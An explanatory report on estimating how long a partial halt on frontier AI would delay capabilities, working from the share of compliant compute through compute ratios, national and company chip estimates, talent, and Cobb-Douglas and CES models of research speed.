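# Estimating how long a partial halt on frontier AI delays progress, from the share of compute that complies

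## What a partial halt is and what a delay estimate must compute

A partial halt on frontier AI requires some developers or countries to stop developing the most capable AI systems and leaves others free to continue. It might come from one government's law, a treaty, or a promise among companies. Any developer or state that carries on, openly or in secret, is a non-participant. A delay estimate is a calculation of how much later a given capability will arrive because of the halt, based on the resources non-participants have, mainly computing power ("compute") and skilled researchers.

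*We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, used "partial pause" for incomplete measures such as regulation full of loopholes. It warned that under such measures, the people most concerned about risk might leave AI development while the less concerned raced ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarised a debate on pausing AI, described how participating governments might ban models above some level of training compute, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export such chips to non-participating governments. The design of a halt therefore partly determines how much compute non-participants hold.

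*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty for a global halt that could postpone superintelligence for decades. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models AI progress, estimates that American restraint alone would gain a year or so at most. Some proposals in late 2026 are narrower still. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories individually adopt common limits and hold at each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour catches up. Such limits bind only the laboratories that adopt them.

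### Why the strongest non-participant sets the date

A capability arrives when the first developer reaches it. Suppose three developers, working independently, would get there in 24, 30 and 60 months. If the fastest one stops, the capability arrives in month 30, six months late. If the two fastest stop, it arrives in month 60, three years late. The delay depends on the earliest arrival among the developers who continue, not on their average, which is month 45 in the first case.

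A developer that is behind gets some of its progress from the leader's publications, models or staff, which is known as spillover. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by about four to eight months in raw capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much Chinese progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The one-year figure is one of the few published estimates for a partial halt. The example above treats the two developers as independent, but with spillover the second would need more than 30 months once the first stopped producing anything to copy.

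The lag is therefore only a first guess at the delay. It is the number of months since the leader reached the capabilities the non-participant has now.

### What research compute does

AI companies use compute to serve customers and to do research, and only the research advances the frontier. Research can take most of the compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies use such a unit to regularly publish how much compute goes to capabilities research and how much to everything else.

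Research compute has three uses: running experiments, running automated researchers, and training new models. In experiments, researchers test which changes to algorithms and training data help, usually at small scale. Automated researchers are AI agents that write code and carry out parts of the research themselves. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its AI R&D compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

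A delay estimate should count the people and agents who direct compute as well as the chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and compute as dependent on each other, since researchers need compute to test their ideas and chips are useful only when researchers have experiments to run on them.

Research and serving customers run on the same kind of chips, so a halt need not switch any off. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's proposal is to require companies to spend all their compute on outside customers. A non-participant can do the reverse and shift chips from customers to research. Its research compute depends partly on how it chooses to divide its chips, so counting them is not enough to determine it.

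The experiments produce algorithmic progress, also called "growth in software efficiency", which is improvement in what a model achieves per unit of training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a recent model that does substantially better than GPT-3 on a standard test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of compute to train. Epoch AI points out that the term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading, since much of the gain may come from better data and not from better algorithms.

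Effective compute combines the two sources of capability:

effective compute = software efficiency × training compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a tenfold gain in efficiency counts for as much as ten times the chips. Because the two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Open Philanthropy bases its forecasts on that sum in a report on how quickly AI might go from partial to full automation of cognitive work. If a developer's training compute and software efficiency each triple every year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year. If its chip supply froze and its efficiency kept tripling, effective compute would still triple each year, which is half the former speed on the logarithmic scale that modellers use for capability. Efficiency would probably grow more slowly than before, though, because the experiments that improve it also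 need compute.

### From the compliant share to a date

Every estimate has to convert the share of compute under the halt into a calendar date. This takes five steps, each of which needs a number that the previous step does not supply. The figures below are invented for illustration.

1. The compliant share is the fraction of the world's AI compute held by those who observe the halt. Let it be 80%, which leaves 20% outside.
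2. The compute ratio, k, is the research compute of the project that would have led without a halt, divided by that of the strongest non-participant. Say the would-be leader did research with 20% of the world's compute. The strongest non-participant owns 10% and gives half of it to research, so it has 5%, and k is 4.
3. Research speed follows from k through the compute elasticity, α: with k times less compute, research goes k^α times slower. If α is 0.5, four times less compute halves the speed. Any difference in talent enters here as well.
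4. Capability growth depends on research speed and on the size of the training runs, which are also smaller for the non-participant. It depends too on the difficulty parameter, β, which describes how fast further algorithmic gains become harder as researchers use up the earlier ones. The result is the slowdown factor, N: how many times longer the non-participant needs to cross the same stretch of capability. Suppose it comes out at 2.
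5. The date of the milestone is the time the leader would have needed, multiplied by N, plus whatever time the non-participant needs to make up its lag.

The second step is the easiest to skip, but the compliant share alone does not determine k. If 80% of compute complies, the other 20% might be scattered among ten equal projects that each give half of their compute to research, in which case k is 20. Or a government might gather all of that 20% into one project that does only research, in which case k is 1 and compute imposes no slowdown.

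Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used under half. Even if all five halted, most of the world's AI chips could remain outside the halt. How much that shortens the delay depends on how many of those chips a single project could gather and who would work on it.

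Published models tend to cover only part of the chain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) covers the later steps, from compute to algorithms to capability to a date. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows towards the end of the decade, the model projects that agents will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. This result describes a general slowdown in compute, so anyone applying the model to a partial halt has to supply the first two steps separately. The model also assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, so it excludes the possibility that automated researchers speed up that progress without more chips.

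### Slowdown factor, delay and length of halt

Discussions of this subject mix up three quantities. The slowdown factor is a ratio of speeds. The delay, D, is the date of a milestone under the halt minus its date without the halt. The length of the halt is how long the participants stay stopped.

If the non-participant starts level with the leader, and the halt lasts until it reaches the milestone, then

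D = (N − 1) × T

where T is the time the leader would have taken. Suppose N is 2, so that the non-participant works at half speed. An interval of two years then takes four, and the delay is two years. An interval of six months takes a year, and the delay is six months. The slowdown factor is the same in both cases and the delay differs by a factor of four. A claim that a halt would make progress "twice as slow" gives no delay until someone names the milestone and says how far off it was.

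That distance is very uncertain. The Open Philanthropy report simulated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The median was 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5. When N is 2, the delay equals this interval, so the same halt could delay full automation by any amount in that range. The simulations are several years old and would give different numbers today, but uncertainty about the interval carries over into any estimate of delay. A given slowdown factor also causes a shorter delay when AI progress is fast, because the milestones are closer together.

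The length of the halt can also limit the delay. If the participants resume work before the non-participant reaches the milestone, they may reach it first, in which case the date depends on how they restart.

### Two limiting cases

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simplified pictures of what happens when a leading laboratory stops doing larger training runs and later resumes. In one, progress continues at the old rate from where it stopped, so a one-year pause delays the laboratory by a year. In the other, progress follows an underlying trend, and the laboratory jumps to where it would have been without the pause. "Overhang" is the usual word for the room to make such a jump.

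The table applies both pictures to a partial halt using simple arithmetic. It assumes that the non-participant starts level with the leader and works at half speed throughout, and that neither shares anything with the other.

| Time to the milestone without a halt | Length of the halt | Delay if progress resumes from where it stopped | Delay if progress jumps to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months | 12 months | none |
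| 24 months | 36 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | none |
| 6 months | 36 months | 6 months | 6 months |

In the last row, the non-participant reaches the milestone after a year, while the leader is still stopped, so how the leader would have restarted doesn't affect the delay. Continuing the halt for two more years doesn't delay that milestone any further. In the second row, the leader resumes after 36 months, and the non-participant would have needed 48. If the leader can jump to the trend, it reaches the milestone as soon as it resumes, which halves the delay.

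How close a returning laboratory comes to a full jump depends on what makes models better. AI Impacts poses a thought experiment about how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with a run of the same size. If it would have been only slightly weaker, a returning laboratory can make up most of the lost ground by paying for one very large run. If it would have been far weaker, the laboratory also needs the algorithms and know-how that people would have built up in the meantime.

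A full jump is doubtful because laboratories learn by iterating, and a very large run goes better if the same team did one a tenth of the size the year before. Better models also help produce the next ones by speeding up research, bringing in revenue and investment, attracting staff and generating data. A laboratory that has stopped loses some of these advantages. A full standstill is also doubtful. The AI Futures Project notes that companies forbidden to train could still stockpile training data, and that their engineers would go on making existing models cheaper to run. Chip factories would keep working. And in a partial halt, unlike a global one, the non-participants go on making discoveries, some of which the returning laboratory can read about or copy.

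Most models of a slowdown therefore fall between the two cases. In these models, some inputs to progress accumulate during the halt and others do not, but the models differ on which inputs accumulate and how much each contributes to progress. AI Impacts also places the answer somewhere in between, but does not know where.

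## How much compute and talent the strongest non-participant has

The examples so far assumed a non-participant that works at half the leader's speed. Its actual speed would depend first on the compute ratio, k. Estimates of the figures used to calculate k changed considerably during 2026.

### Compute by country

Two sources from 2025 give nearly the same split. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI development, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, gave 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union.

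The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The *Blueprint* takes its shares from a count of known AI supercomputers, and the AI Futures Project cites a similar count to support its own. Such counts miss most of the world's chips. The *Blueprint* shows 1.08 million H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, but OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million by the end of that year.

Newer estimates start from customs records and production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These October 2026 figures replace the older estimates of 75% and 15%. They leave about 18% for all other countries, which is consistent with the older estimate of 5% for the European Union.

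ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, counts China's compute by source: about 460,000 H100-equivalents of legally imported chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips and 904,000 of domestic ones. That makes 1.8 million inside the country, or 9% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide. Chinese companies also rent about a million more in foreign data centres, which brings the total to 2.8 million, or 14%, but a halt might well cut off access to the rented chips.

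Both figures are rough. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggling is one reason for the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

Comparisons between the countries vary for similar reasons. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives the United States about seven times China's compute, which matches Epoch AI's shares, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. Chinese sources show a much narrower gap. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports an estimate by a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering that the United States has 46% of global computing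 capacity and China has 21%. That estimate covers computing capacity in general, so it does not replace the figures for AI chips.

A chip and its owner can also be under different governments. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and they build some of their data centres abroad. A law that binds American companies would cover those foreign sites, but a treaty that binds states by territory might not. The share of compute that complies is therefore uncertain even when we know which countries are taking part.

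### Compute by company

The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, barely 1%. The estimate for Google is out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. But estimating k requires the compute that one frontier project uses, and Google's total overstates this because Google rents many of its chips to other firms and runs search and advertising on others. Ownership figures understate the compute available to OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of what they use.

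Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use directly. The table shows its median figures for December 2025. The shares are those figures divided by two world totals, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then and the 16 million that were probably running if chips take about three months to install.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share of chips sold | Share of chips probably running |
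|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 9% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 8% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 6% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 5% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 3% | 4% |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error, because the range for DeepMind is 1 to 2.5 million. The ranking has probably changed since. Epoch AI notes that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI, and that OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute.

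The 1% figure for DeepSeek has no such update, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far. DeepSeek may also be the wrong company to use, because ByteDance and Alibaba rent large numbers of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. A ByteDance cluster in Malaysia is the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute. If either company has several times DeepSeek's compute, a k calculated from DeepSeek is several times too high.

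### One compliant share, several compute ratios

Suppose a halt covers 85% of the world's AI compute and China, with the other 15%, stays out. These shares are 2025 figures from the AI Futures Project, which used them to compare two countries in a race, so applying them to a halt is only an illustration.

If Chinese compute stays scattered among many companies, the strongest non-participant might be DeepSeek with 1%. Taking the middle of the range for OpenAI, 7.5%, as the would-be leader's share gives

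k = 7.5 / 1 = 7.5

The group's own scenario has China gather most of its chips into a single national project that commands 10% of world compute. It expected the leading American project to grow as well, to between 15% and 20%. With the leader at 15%,

k = 15 / 10 = 1.5

The compliant share is 85% in both calculations, but k differs between them by a factor of five. The change in the leader's share hides part of the effect of pooling, as the full set of combinations shows.

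| Would-be leader's share of world compute | k if the strongest non-participant has 1% | k if it has 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 15% | 15 | 1.5 |

Pooling divides k by ten for any given leader. If k is below 1, the non-participant has more compute than the project it replaces, so compute no longer slows the research.

Using 2026 figures changes the inputs more than the result. China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own soil. If it pooled two thirds of them, the same proportion as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the national project would have 1.2 million. OpenAI has 1.74 million, so k would be about 1.4. If nobody pooled chips and DeepSeek still had 1% of the chips sold, or 200,000, k would be about 9.

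A halt with a similar compliant share could leave a quite different non-participant. If only the United States and China joined, the halt would cover about 82% of compute, and the rest would be spread across many countries, none with a frontier project of comparable size. In that case, k would be high unless such countries combined their compute in a joint frontier developer, as Abecassis and colleagues propose. The European Union alone plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

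Whether China will pool its chips is harder to judge. The AI Futures Project assumed near-complete pooling by 2027, choosing to be generous to China. The evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the domestic chip supply as fragmented among developers, but Li reports that China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a network to connect computing facilities across the country.

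Pooling would also have to work across many sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. If Colossus 2 has reached the 1.4 million H100-equivalents its owner was aiming for, the Chinese site has roughly 100,000, and a national project of 1.2 million would need about a dozen such sites. Splitting compute across sites is a bigger problem for a single very large training run than for experiments, which are mostly small and can run separately.

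### How much of the compute does useful research

The calculations above divide one stock of chips by another, as if both developers used their chips for the same purposes and equally well. A fuller version multiplies three ratios:

k = (C_L / C_N) × (r_L / r_N) × (e_L / e_N)

L is the would-be leader and N is the strongest non-participant. C is a developer's total compute in H100-equivalents, r is the fraction it uses for research, and e is the useful work it gets from each nominal H100-equivalent.

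The research fraction can change k as much as a large difference in chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, which leaves about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. For a Chinese project with 1.2 million H100-equivalents, k would be 1.4 if it also gave half to research and 0.7 if it gave everything. The fraction also affects which company is the would-be leader. If Anthropic split its chips at the end of 2025 the way it later split its compute spending, with under a third for customers, it had about 800,000 H100-equivalents for research, nearly as many as OpenAI despite a much smaller total.

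By contrast, counting chips in H100-equivalents can understate how much research a fleet can support. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, which ignores memory, networking and software. ChinaTalk gives the example of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. It counts as only 0.15 of an H100, although it is arguably better than an H100 at serving models to users. China bought about 1.5 million H20s. A project could move its customers onto those chips and use its better ones for research.

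Chinese-made chips may do less useful work than their nominal compute suggests. ChinaTalk counts them as half of the compute inside China and notes that no outsider has established how well Huawei's chips and software perform. Epoch AI reports high defect rates, which make large training runs harder. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that domestic chips have passed half of sales, while frontier training still relies on Nvidia. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so those may also fall short of their nominal compute. If these problems cut the useful work per nominal unit to 70% of the leader's, k would rise by a factor of 1.4.

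From late 2022 to late 2023, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which do roughly as much arithmetic as the A100 and H100 but exchange data with other chips more slowly. An H800 still counts as one H100-equivalent, so the measure leaves out this difference. Slower data exchange reduces performance most in big training runs spread over thousands of chips, and less in experiments that fit on a few.

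### Rented compute that a halt might cut off

Rented chips make up over a third of China's total in ChinaTalk's count, but their number is the least certain part of that count, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which suggests that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubts that they can, because of long-distance communication delays.

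If China could pool two thirds of the compute it rents as well as two thirds of what it owns, the national project would have 1.9 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.2 million, and k against OpenAI would be 0.9 instead of 1.4.

When Tan wrote in May 2026, American law allowed Chinese firms to rent restricted chips, even in data centres inside the United States. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government regulate such rentals as exports. According to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, a rule of 31 May 2026 extended licensing requirements to any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer is located. The rule restricts new chip purchases, but a Chinese firm can still rent chips from a cloud company that has no Chinese parent. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026)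 cites a forecast from the *South China Morning Post* that the compute China uses through foreign clouds will grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

A cut-off would be difficult in practice because many of the contracts run for five to seven years and the host countries would lose revenue. Tan also says a developer can get around a ban by spreading a training run over several data centres, renting through shell companies or disguising its location.

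A halt could even increase the compute available to non-participants. If participating companies had to give all their compute to outside customers, as one option in the AI Futures Project's proposal requires, chips once used for research would enter the rental market. Developers in non-participating countries or companies could rent those chips unless the rules excluded them. Exports could also add to a non-participant's compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so such a sale would more than double the stock inside China.

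### Talent

Talent has no common unit like the H100-equivalent, and much less is known about where the best researchers work than about compute. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or now work in a country other than the United States and China. They argue that a well-funded partnership could "call home" a large proportion of them. But the figure combines origin with present workplace, so it does not show how many of the 87 work at American companies. Ranking by citations also favors researchers who publish, while frontier laboratories keep much of their work secret.

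AI researchers do move between countries for work. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Ilya Sutskever, who was born in Russia, grew up in Israel, studied in Canada and became a leading researcher in the United States. According to Freedom Frequency, Chinese researchers move to America for higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. A halt would make the compute less of a draw, because researchers at the halted companies could no longer use it for frontier work. A non-participant could offer them that work, though with fewer chips per project unless it had pooled them. Some would refuse because they supported the halt or did not want to emigrate. A non-participant working in secret would have more trouble recruiting, since the AI Futures Project observes that many researchers would quit if their employer isolated them on a military base.

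Researchers who did move to the non-participant would add to its workforce and bring knowledge of the leader's methods. Their labour would speed up its research from then on, while their knowledge would mostly give it a one-time boost in catching up. A model with a single term for talent cannot separate these effects.

Most models leave out talent or count it only as a quantity of labour. The AI Futures Project gives three reasons for emphasizing compute: algorithmic secrets leak, so no country stays far ahead for long; the United States is probably ahead in algorithms anyway; and researchers need compute to test their ideas. To illustrate the third, it cites its own model, in which a thousand times more researchers, all as good as the best humans, make progress only 25 times faster. It therefore says that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would make little difference.

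The conclusion is too strong when k is small. If research speed rises as a fixed power of labour, a 25-fold gain in speed from a thousandfold increase in labour implies an exponent of about 0.47. Twice the talent would then make research 1.4 times faster, and four times the talent 1.9 times faster. With a compute elasticity of 0.5, a k of 1.5 slows research by a factor of only 1.2, so even twice the talent would more than offset it. A k of 7.5 slows research by a factor of 2.7, which even four times the talent would not offset. The exponent is crude because the simulated researchers are better than an average workforce as well as more numerous, and allowing for that would lower it.

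Compute alone doesn't explain some companies' results. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant compute and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with far less compute, but it could learn from the leaders' published work. It had also probably spent about $1.6 billion, according to the AI Futures Project, not the $6 million given in early reports.

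Automated researchers strengthen the case for a single labour term. Parrack argues that more compute means more AI researchers as well as more parallel experiments. If AI agents do most of the research, a developer's workforce depends on how many agents its chips can run and how capable they are. A non-participant with a quarter of the leader's research compute could then run only a quarter as many agents of the same kind, and its human talent would matter less.

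## How much AI research slows when compute is cut

A developer with a quarter of the leader's research compute may do research at more than a quarter of the leader's speed, because its staff can choose experiments more carefully and run them at a smaller scale. How much speed it loses depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amount of each input. Here the output is the speed of algorithmic progress, and the inputs are research compute and labour, human or automated.

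### Research speed as a power of compute

The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard choice in economics, multiplies powers of the inputs:

research speed = c × K^α × L^δ

K is research compute, L is labour and c is a constant. The exponents α and δ are elasticities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. With an α of 0.4, 1% more compute makes research about 0.4% faster. For large cuts, a developer with k times less compute and the same labour works k^α times slower.

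| Compute ratio k | Slowdown if α = 0.4 | If α = 0.7 | If α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 |

For a pooled Chinese project with a k of 1.4, the choice of α hardly matters, since research would go between 1.1 and 1.4 times slower. For DeepSeek alone, with a k of about 9, research could go between 2.4 and 9 times slower.

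These figures compare developers with equally good algorithms, and they give the slowdown in research, not the delay to a capability.

The exponents can add up to less than 1. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling both inputs less than doubles the speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI labour replacing human labour in research, represents this loss with a "stepping-on-toes parameter".

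### Estimates of α

Most estimates of α come from asking people. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI will automate AI research. In the model, ten times the experiment compute produces about 2.5 times the research effort, so α is 0.4. The group got this number from interviews and surveys of AI researchers. The group says that data support only some of the model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Survey answers behind its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, imply an α of 0.43.

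A commenter on Josephson (2025), *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gave a similar number. Josephson argued that the most valuable algorithms need a lot of compute to discover. The commenter disagreed with much of the argument but accepted that less compute would slow research, and estimated that the same human researchers with a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. That matches an α between 0.4 and 0.5, but it isn't independent evidence, because the commenter checked the figure against the *AI 2027* survey.

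Some guesses at α are much lower. Another commenter supposed that Anthropic would get 1.18 times the output from twice the chips and 1.5 times from twice the researchers. The first figure implies an α of 0.24, so a tenfold cut in compute would slow research by a factor of 1.7.

Company budgets offer a rough check on α, the exponent of compute. If the Cobb-Douglas formula holds and a company minimises its costs, it spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for the rest, its exponent would be twice that of labour. OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, a ratio of 1.4. If the exponents summed to 1, α would be 0.67 by the first ratio and 0.59 by the second. Duplicated work lowers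 both exponents, so an α of 0.4 is compatible with these budgets. The Anthropic guess is incompatible with them, because it makes labour's exponent more than twice that of compute. The budget method may be at fault, since companies also buy chips to earn revenue or to have them ready for later research.

Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out of the formula in their time-horizon forecast, so nothing in it can compensate for lost compute. α is then 1, unless parallel experiments duplicate one another.

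### Why automation raises α

The commenter who expected a fivefold cut in compute to halve the speed of human researchers expected it to make fully automated research 3.5 times slower. The slowdown is larger for automated researchers because they run on the same chips as the experiments.

When humans do the research, a cut in compute reduces the number of experiments they can run but not the number of researchers. The commenter gave experiment compute an exponent of 0.5, so a fivefold cut would make research about 5^0.5 = 2.2 times slower.

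When AI agents do the research, five times less compute also means five times fewer agents. Each agent still thinks as fast and as well as before, so the project loses only parallel workers. Losing those costs less than an equal loss of speed, because ten researchers working side by side get less done than one researcher who works ten times faster. The commenter gave the speed of labour an exponent of 0.5 and halved it for the number of workers, to 0.25. Adding the two effects of compute gives

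α = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75

and research goes 5^0.75 = 3.3 times slower. The commenter rounded this up to 3.5 because experiments may matter more when labour is plentiful, and because a shortage of chips might make the agents slower as well as fewer. The *AI 2027* survey gives somewhat different exponents, 0.43 for experiments and 0.32 for parallel labour, but the same total.

By this reasoning, a non-participant with a tenth of the leader's compute would work about 3 times slower if humans did the research and almost 6 times slower if AI agents did. A halt would therefore slow a non-participant with little compute more if it began after research was automated. Automation was still partial in 2026, so the slowdown would probably have been between these two figures.

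In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) rejects the assumption that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. A project can coordinate only so many researchers at once, and some experiments must wait for the results of others, so chips beyond some limit add little. If a leader with ten times the non-participant's compute could use only half of it well, the effective k would be 5, and with an α of 0.75 progress would slow by a factor of 3.3 instead of 5.6. Trammell expects AI agents to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their logs, but nobody has measured the limit.

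### When labour cannot replace compute

In the Cobb-Douglas formula, enough extra labour can make up for any loss of compute. Many people who work on AI doubt this, since even a brilliant researcher has to test ideas. A more general formula lets the ease of replacement vary:

research speed = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on compute, and ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Because σ is constant in this formula, the formula is called "constant elasticity of substitution", or CES. When σ is 1, it becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a developer with very little of one can make up for it with more of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research. At 0, each experiment needs a fixed amount of labour, and any surplus of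 either input is useless.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, works out how far labour alone could speed up research when the inputs are complements. Set today's compute, labour and speed all to 1, let γ be 0.5 and let ρ be −0.2. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains. The speed then approaches

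0.5^(1/−0.2) = 2^5 = 32

An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress at most 32 times faster. This limit depends heavily on ρ. It is about 6 times when ρ is −0.4 and 1,024 times when ρ is −0.1. Epoch AI took the −0.4 value from a study of American manufacturing.

This ceiling also applies to a non-participant, and it falls in proportion to compute. With a tenth of the leader's chips, the non-participant could reach at most 3.2 times the leader's original speed if ρ were −0.2, and at most 0.57 times if ρ were −0.4. In the second case, it could not fully replace the halted leader, however much talent it had.

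Forethought thinks ρ in AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, closer to Cobb-Douglas than most economic estimates. Those estimates come from manufacturing industries in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they count workers without adjusting for ability. Ability seems to matter a great deal in AI research. The median estimate from eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. But these are mostly reasons to distrust the manufacturing estimates, not measurements of ρ in AI research.

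The AI Futures Project's model has a similar limit. Extra coding labour helps less and less as experiment compute becomes the bottleneck, and coding labour alone can raise research effort by a factor of 15 at most. Because of this limit, automation can raise α in a second way. In a CES formula with γ at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, α is 0.5 when labour and compute are in balance. Multiplying labour by 1,000 raises α to 0.8, because further gains then depend mostly on compute.

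### What company spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what AI companies buy. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company will buy many more chips per employee if it can easily replace people with chips, and hardly any more if it can't. They gathered headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. They then estimated σ as the percentage by which research compute per employee rose for each 1% rise in the price of labour relative to compute.

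The estimated σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But this calculation assumes that a given amount of compute is equally useful for research however large the leading models are. Near-frontier experiments need more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which they took to be proportional to research compute divided by training compute. This time σ was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

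The two answers differ because computation became far cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments rose in price faster than wages did. Labour's share of spending fell as computation became cheaper, as one would expect if companies were replacing labour with chips. But companies did not shift their spending towards labour when experiments became more expensive, which they would have done if labour could have replaced experiments.

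Both results survived most of the checks. For DeepMind alone, which had the best wage data, σ was 2.30 for raw compute and −0.01 for frontier experiments. With data from 2020 onwards, the estimates were 1.49 and −0.77. A different way of calculating compute prices reduced the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, just below 1, which would make the inputs complements.

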